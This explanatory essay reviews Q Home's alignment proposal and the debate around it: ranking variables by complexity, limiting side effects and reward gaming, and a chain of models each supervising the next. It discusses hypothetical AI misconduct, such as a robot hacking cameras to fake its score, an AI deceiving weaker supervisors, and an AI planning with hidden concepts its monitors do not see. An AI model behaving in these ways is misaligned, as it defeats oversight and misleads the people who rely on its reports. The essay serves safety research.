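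That seems right, because two models can fit the same video without anyone knowing which part of either is the dog. Q Home would allow only programs whose internal structure looks like simple patterns in the sensory data, so that the physical dog resembles the dog-shaped pixels it causes. Q Home claims that such a program must exist for any physical object people value, but this claim is only as well supported as the principle about human values it depends on.

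### Natural abstractions and latent knowledge

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, is a better-known reason for expecting to find diamonds inside an AI's world-model. It holds that many kinds of minds will learn approximately the same high-level concepts. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* treats naturalness as a matter of degree, with a concept being more natural the more strongly it is favoured by most of the algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently.

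Q Home says their method would work even if the hypothesis were false. An AI might never arrive at the concept of a diamond by itself, but the concept should still have a fairly simple definition in terms of what humans can follow and influence. Their example is "objects that are easy to manipulate with the hand". They don't know whether this is a natural abstraction in general, but it should be one for an AI with a mechanical hand.

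The two approaches may agree more often than this suggests. In *The conversation*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant wondered whether pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns, and would be useless to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle. The reply was that pressure would still be natural because, together with temperature and volume, it summarises nearly everything about a gas's earlier state that helps to predict its later state. If many everyday concepts are like pressure, a search that starts from human abilities and one that ignores them should find many of the same objects. They would differ mainly over concepts useful only to creatures like us.

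Q Home also hopes to help with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Researchers often picture a predictor, which forecasts what a camera will show, and a reporter, which answers questions about what is really happening. The reporter is meant to translate the predictor's knowledge directly, but training may instead produce one that gives whatever answer a human watching the video would believe. Both kinds give the same answers until the video is misleading.

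Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* presents a simple case of finding an object inside a predictive model. The game of life is an infinite grid of cells that changes according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of cells that reappears one square away diagonally every four steps. The rules define cells but not gliders, just as quantum field theory doesn't define strawberries, and the organisation thinks the same ideas would apply to finding either object. Q Home's simplicity properties look well suited to gliders, which travel steadily and keep returning to the same shape while individual cells turn on and off.

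Real predictors may be much less tidy. One earlier proposal was to train a series of gradually more complex predictors and keep each reporter similar to the one before. But there may be fundamentally different ways to predict the world, and a reporter can't change gradually from one to another. Q Home says the principle could be used to prove that successive predictors need not differ so much, but no such proof exists yet. A proof would have to cover changes like the one physicists made when they stopped treating heat as a fluid and began treating it as motion.

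### Food, friendship and more complicated wants

Several commenters on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* rejected its starting point. Davidmanheim pointed out that people pursued delicious food for millennia, and got better at making it, without understanding food chemistry or the brain. Q Home replied that people can care about tastes, about the particular chemicals that produce them, or about keeping the present connection between the two, and only caring about the chemicals requires knowing chemistry.

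Davidmanheim objected that tasting a few dishes tells people little about the dishes they haven't tried, and that guesses get worse the further they go from familiar cases. Q Home answered that the AI wouldn't have to make such guesses, because the method isn't meant to learn human values in detail. Davidmanheim also denied that comprehension limits what people care about, arguing that people don't comprehend their values. Their brains judge whatever is in front of them, and they make up reasons afterwards. Q Home responded that the brain processes behind these judgments could themselves count as part of the human ability to comprehend.

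This makes the principle easier to defend but less useful. If comprehension includes everything a brain does, people can obviously care only about what their brains can respond to. But the method also requires that a few simple properties, such as speed and continuity, capture what people can comprehend. It's hard to see how these would explain why one song is beautiful and another dull.

Q Home recognises the difficulty. They answer that people remember experiences poorly, can't access one another's and have few ways of controlling their own, so an AI shouldn't need to understand much about how experiences work to respect human values. For example, it can avoid killing a film's audience without knowing what makes the film good. The argument is convincing for killing, but less so for another item on Q Home's list, not interfering with human brains. An AI that doesn't understand how films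 affect people might have trouble telling a moving film from a manipulative one.

TsviBT gave friendship and fun as counterexamples. A friend, TsviBT argued, is a mind that you never fully comprehend and that can always surprise you, "which is part of the point". Q Home replied that in such cases people care about comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things, and compared a friend to a random number generator in a video game. A player can't follow the generator's current value but can easily want it to keep working as it does now.

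TsviBT thought that this described short-term versions of values rather than the values themselves. An AI capable of killing everyone would have to think in novel ways, and human values would have to carry over into its new ideas. Q Home found this notion of value too demanding for the purpose. For a task-directed AGI, it may be enough that people can understand and ask for a friend's survival. It's less clear that they could say in advance which changes to the friend would spoil the friendship, especially if the AI can think of changes that nobody has imagined.

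TristanTrim asked about values that become more complicated over time. A very short equation defines the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endless detail, and human values might similarly have a simple source but make very exacting demands on the world. TristanTrim wanted to improve their own mind and develop more articulate preferences, and somebody who kept doing this could end up caring about arbitrarily complicated things. Q Home answered that the principle only has to be true of people's current values, since some of today's concepts should be enough to make a task-directed AGI safe.

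TristanTrim suspected that wanting to have certain preferences in the future amounts to already having them. If so, the complicated values would be present from the start. Q Home could have used the random number generator example again here. People's wish to keep developing is easy to understand even if nobody can predict where it will lead, so an AI could leave them room to develop without knowing what they will eventually want.

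## Using the ranking to limit side effects, cheating and deception

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* also uses the ranking to restrict how an AI acts. If people rarely care about hard variables for their own sake, an AI that needs them for an ordinary task may be doing something nobody wanted. Q Home applies this idea to side effects, Goodharting and deception, and still intends the system to be a task-directed AGI.

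All of this assumes that the AI is more than a trained neural network and forms its concepts in a special language that lets designers measure how complex each concept is. Q Home spelled out this assumption only in the comments, doesn't know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks such as today's leading systems, and doesn't promise that the proposals would be practical.

### Pink cars

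Suppose people ask an AI to paint all cars pink while otherwise changing as little as possible. The AI might try to cancel the consequences of its own work, for example by obscuring people's vision so that nobody notices the colour. An AI that cures cancer might kill enough people to return the death rate to its old level. Q Home takes this problem from Arbital. People want some consequences to remain, but they never list them.

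Under Q Home's rule, effects are acceptable by default if easy variables can explain them, but not if only harder variables can. The AI may use paint, because spots of paint are easy to follow and influence, but it may not steer individual water droplets through the air to create a rainbow-like illusion of pink cars. A person's mood may change because they notice a pink car, but not because the car has some strange subliminal effect on them. The rule also covers precautions, so the AI may try to use few drops of paint but shouldn't try to minimise its effect on individual atoms.

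Some hard variables are contained in easy ones. Few people can follow a chess player's thinking, but anyone can see which piece the player moves. Flu has complicated effects on the body, but it's easy to understand that people catch it from someone who coughs near them. Q Home suggests using this to search for unusual sources of complicated effects.

The rule seems better at catching strange methods than crude ones. An AI could lock people indoors to stop them from noticing the cars, and a locked door is as easy to follow as a spot of paint. For killing, brainwashing and disempowerment, Q Home relies on a further claim that simple concepts are enough for an AI to prevent them, even if those concepts can't give a nuanced definition of "human" or "brainwashing". Q Home hopes to prove this but says the idea must be fully formalised first.

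### The stone-collecting robot

Q Home's approach to Goodharting starts from the intuition that someone can get better at a task by trying new combinations of familiar actions, but only up to a point. To improve further, they need more complicated actions and have to consider more obscure facts. If designers could map an AI's internal variables onto the ranking, they could measure how hard the AI was optimising.

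In Q Home's main example, designers want a superintelligent robot to put stones in a pile. They score it on whether a few cameras record it doing so. The robot can earn its score by picking up stones, which involves only the movements of the robot and the stones. It can also hack the cameras and fake the video, but that requires much harder variables. Q Home argues that the robot has to collect real stones as long as it keeps to the easier variables.

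Q Home claims more generally that an agent using variables of a certain rank can't game its objective unless something starts to exploit harder ones. Another agent might hack the cameras or, less probably, a change in the environment might have the same effect. Collecting real stones would then suddenly make no difference to the score, and the robot could notice this and report it or stop it. Designers could also make exceptions, such as allowing harder variables where the robot has to hack an enemy's cameras to steal the enemy's stones. The robot would then make sure that the hacking didn't spread.

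Q Home assumes that the designers have chosen the objective with "minimal competence" and that the environment is fairly stable. The proposal depends heavily on the first assumption. For example, a robot could cheat by holding a photograph of a pile of stones in front of a camera, and a photograph is no harder to move than a stone. Q Home could say that competent designers wouldn't use cameras that a photograph can fool, but then the designers have to think of all the easy ways to cheat. That would still be progress, because people are more likely to anticipate a photograph than an attack on the camera's software.

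Speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, supplies another example. If speed is supposed to measure how well someone plays, glitches such as teleportation defeat the purpose. Q Home expects a glitch to leave at least some of these signs:

- an easy variable behaves abnormally, as when the character moves far too fast
- the player does something that looks like a waste of time unless one knows about harder variables, such as hitting a wall repeatedly
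- slightly different play changes the result in a way that easy variables can't explain, because a particular series of innocent moves had triggered the glitch by accident

The ranking ties glitches to what humans can follow, unlike the "glitch-like" rule that Q Home rejected in 2022. It may also flag some honest skill, such as a chess master's queen sacrifice, which can look like a blunder to a beginner. Q Home would presumably call the sacrifice a new combination of familiar moves, so the check would have to distinguish a deep plan from a strange mechanism.

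### Two related ideas, as Q Home reads them

Shard theory proposes that reinforcement learning gives an agent many context-dependent values, or "shards", instead of a single drive to maximise reward. One argument associated with it warns against making an agent care about evaluations of its plans. If an agent wants plans that a smart judge expects to produce many diamonds, it can succeed by fooling the judge without producing any diamonds. Q Home restates the advice as making agents value easy variables for their own sake, so that they won't Goodhart by manipulating hard ones. Q Home also reads much of shard theory as claiming that agents learn to value easy variables early in training, and that this later protects those values from Goodharting.

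Q Home thinks the principle should hold for any agent whose intelligence and values develop gradually, provided it doesn't completely abandon its old values. Even if it does hold, what is easy for the agent early in training may not be easy for people. For example, the random number generator might be simpler than the picture of Mario for a program that reads a game's memory directly.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to notice when an AI produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. For example, the stone robot's cameras normally show a pile because there is one, but they could show the same pile because they were hacked. In Q Home's version, researchers split a model into versions with more or less structure. They look for the version with the least structure that explains most training examples of something people care about, and its hidden variables are the ones that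 matter. Q Home considers this very similar to their own principle, but more ambitious, because it involves claims about all possible models, and more abstract, because it uses nothing specific to human values.

The entry on this work in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* does not mention layers of structure. The researchers look for explanations of how a neural network behaves and use them to predict when a new input will lead to extreme behaviour. They currently aim to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running it on samples would. So the ideas may be similar, but this research starts with neural networks, which Q Home's proposal can't yet handle.

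### From Einstein to the village idiot

A capable AI will sometimes need variables that people can't understand. Q Home makes two claims about what people, or a simpler AI, could still find out.

**Claim A** is that someone who understands easier variables but not harder ones can still learn which hard variable is most similar to a given easy one, and whether it causes the easy one. They can also learn whether changing a hard variable helps or harms their values, whether the change is necessary, and whether the variable belongs to a particular part of their picture of the world.

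**Claim B** is about two world-models, a simple one that may describe things that don't exist and a more complicated one that describes real things. The claim is that, for anything in the simple model, an automatic check can determine whether something in the complicated model corresponds to it, or whether searching for a match would take too many resources.

Q Home illustrates both claims with a patient who knows nothing about the body. The patient can understand a doctor who says that something incomprehensible could kill them, or that changing it is necessary to keep them alive. If the doctor wants to change something without considering whether the change is necessary, the patient can tell that the doctor doesn't respect their values. Conversely, if the patient reports that something is moving inside their body from one hand to the other, the doctor will know whether there is a scientific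 explanation, or that finding one would take too much work. Q Home compares this to Ramsification, a philosophical method of defining unfamiliar terms by the roles they play.

But the patient is relying on the doctor to be honest. For Claim A to help against deception, the patient would need to learn that a treatment was necessary without taking the doctor's word for it. Q Home says the principle makes this knowledge available automatically, but hasn't specified a procedure.

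Q Home combines the claims in a metaphor. Someone clones Einstein and simplifies the clone's brain a little. The clone may turn out crazy, believing in things that don't exist, or "bizarre", believing in things that would take Einstein too much effort to verify. Claim B is supposed to detect both problems, and a clone with either one is discarded and replaced. Claim A is supposed to show whether Einstein is deceiving the clone. Repeating the procedure produces a chain of people, each slightly simpler than the last, that ends with a village idiot. Einstein can't deceive the village idiot because nobody in the chain can deceive the next person. Einstein stands for an incomprehensible AI and the village idiot for one that people can easily interpret.

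This would be a way to elicit latent knowledge, but only under three conditions:

- it is cheap to translate brains into models made of ranked variables
- describing Einstein's thinking requires nothing more complex than Vn
- producing a clone that is neither crazy nor bizarre doesn't take forever

To build an AGI, Q Home would create a series of AI models, M1 to Mn, one for each class of variables. People would verify the simplest models. An automated check would then ensure that each model couldn't deceive the slightly simpler one before it. Roughly, no model should aim to earn reward by manipulating variables that are harder than the ones it is allowed to use. The last model should have at least human-level intelligence and be able to reason about any concept humans find even minimally intuitive.

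Q Home wants proofs that the links hold, probably because even small failure rates add up over a long chain. If there were 50 links, each 99% reliable and independent of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 60% of the time. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, another entry in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and tries to measure where supervision breaks down as the models become more capable. One critique listed in the review is that strong models may deceive weak ones, the failure Q Home hopes to rule out.

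### Whose simplicity, and with what technology?

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, found the post interesting but thought the free choice of language was a big problem. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages *U* and *W*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

$$|K_U(x)-K_W(x)|\le c$$

Here *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity in each language. The constant is the same for all objects, but it may be much larger than the difference in complexity between paint and a rainbow-like illusion. Steiner worried that an AI would therefore do things that were simple in its own representation and complicated in ours.

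Q Home replied that there are many somewhat different scales of complexity, but humans and the AI share all of them, so designers can choose any. They would start with properties that humans definitely find easy and gradually allow harder ones. Q Home expects this to capture everything important to human values long before it reaches concepts that defeat the best mathematicians and physicists, because a good life rarely requires the most advanced knowledge of the day.

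Q Home's use of properties like speed helps with Steiner's problem, because a fly moves just as fast whichever programming language describes it. But the problem remains if an AI uses its own representation, because somebody still has to work out which of its internal variables represents the fly.

Steiner also pointed out that pink paint is a sophisticated product that seems easy only because society has made it a commodity. An AI starting with no technology could probably hack human minds before it could recreate the supply chain of the paint company Sherwin-Williams. If designers count existing technology, the AI will switch to holograms or mind hacks once those become easy.

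Q Home answered with three cases. If a technology is as hard to understand as hacking a human, the AI should either not build it or keep its complicated workings almost completely away from people. If it is easier to understand but needs more resources, people can grant the AI those resources, which they should be controlling anyway. And if people have already invented something that affects them in complicated ways, such as drugs, that doesn't mean the AI should invent more.

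Q Home added that technology can't have changed both what is easy at a deep level and how people pursue most of their fundamental values. If it had, life without technology would seem to lack nearly everything worthwhile. This is a reasonable argument about the past, but it may not hold for future technology such as Steiner's holograms. A reliable hologram might even count as easy to comprehend, for the same reason that a stone knife does.

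Steiner's last point was that a fuzzy metric makes hopeful conclusions easy to reach and hard to trust. Q Home replied that the idea is attractive because it comes with a story about why it logically can't fail, or why its flaws should be easy to predict and fix. Q Home agreed that it was too early to believe that story.

### Hidden concepts and useful ones

In *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022), TsviBT later asked how anyone could tell which concepts an AI was acting through. TsviBT discusses the hope that people could watch an AI's thoughts for harmful plans. This would be easier if the AI used something like our concept of a coffee cup whenever it made plans involving one. But it might also have a separate concept that served some of the same purposes. A politician, for example, may use one idea of poverty in press conferences and another when making decisions. Similarly, an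 AI could plan with one concept while its monitors watched the other.

New ideas make this worse. TsviBT's *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023) describes a mind that grows beyond human activity as thinking in a language people don't speak and using skills they don't have. TsviBT thought Q Home had made the task even harder by trying to forbid certain concepts without using those concepts to identify them.

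Q Home replied that the special language was meant to prevent harmful doubles. If the AI can think only in that language, all its concepts have a measurable complexity, and limiting it to sufficiently simple ones should prevent it from doing a task in a "weird" way. But simple concepts can combine into complicated ones, just as very simple operations make up every computer program. The language would therefore have to measure combinations of concepts as well as individual ones, and prevent the AI from hiding a forbidden concept in a long series of permitted steps.

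TsviBT also suspected a "shell game" in the chain of models. To be useful, the last model must contain knowledge that humans lack, yet a simpler model has to evaluate its plans. TsviBT thought that making an AI useful while it generates concepts in a safe language was "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem." People can train a system to report where the cheese is in a maze because they can check the answer, but that doesn't show how to handle ideas they can't evaluate.

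Q Home agreed that defining such a language more or less restates the problem, but said they had also described its core principle, which they argued should be sufficient. In their example of protecting a diamond, the simpler model treats the diamond as a basic object, while the next model represents clouds of atoms. Once the ranking has picked out the right cloud, the simpler model can learn which of the next model's plans would preserve it and whether they do anything weird to it unnecessarily. Q Home admitted that checking whether something is necessary is probably hard and may need another insight.

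The step before that also looks hard. Identifying the atoms that make up the diamond isn't enough for the simpler model to predict what a plan will do to them. If only the more complicated model can predict this, the simpler one has to rely on predictions from the model it is supposed to be checking.

Another commenter, plex, was more enthusiastic, calling the idea "actually pretty cool" and possibly a critical insight. One of the big challenges plex mentioned was that the restriction probably limits an AI's power a lot. Q Home accepts some limit, since the last model can't be arbitrarily smarter than humans, but it would still be a general intelligence that doesn't imitate people and may know things they don't.

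### Centers and milestones

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists the post as one of ten outputs under "Natural abstractions", in the "Ontology Identification" group. Its compilers say they aren't specialists in most of the areas covered and spent about two hours on each entry. The category fits Q Home's search for diamonds better than the applications to side effects and cheating.

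By 2026, Q Home's profile included several short notes that were also about small, understandable checks. In one, Q Home argues that something much less intelligent than you can still plot against you, and that this applies to processes inside a mind as well as to other people. Q Home concludes that every coherent mind must have a "mind center", a minimal computation that can check whether all the others are aligned. The mind center resembles the simplest model in the chain, but it would have to check everything itself, without intermediaries.

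Another note compares two rules of thumb in chess. A player with more material will often win, and such a player will often increase their advantage. The second rule helps explain the first and divides the path to victory into milestones, so an observer can check during the game whether the advantage is growing. Q Home thinks any safe reasoning should probably be divisible in this way. Milestones could let a simpler model check progress at each stage of a plan it doesn't fully understand, though an AI trying to deceive that model might meet every milestone except the last.
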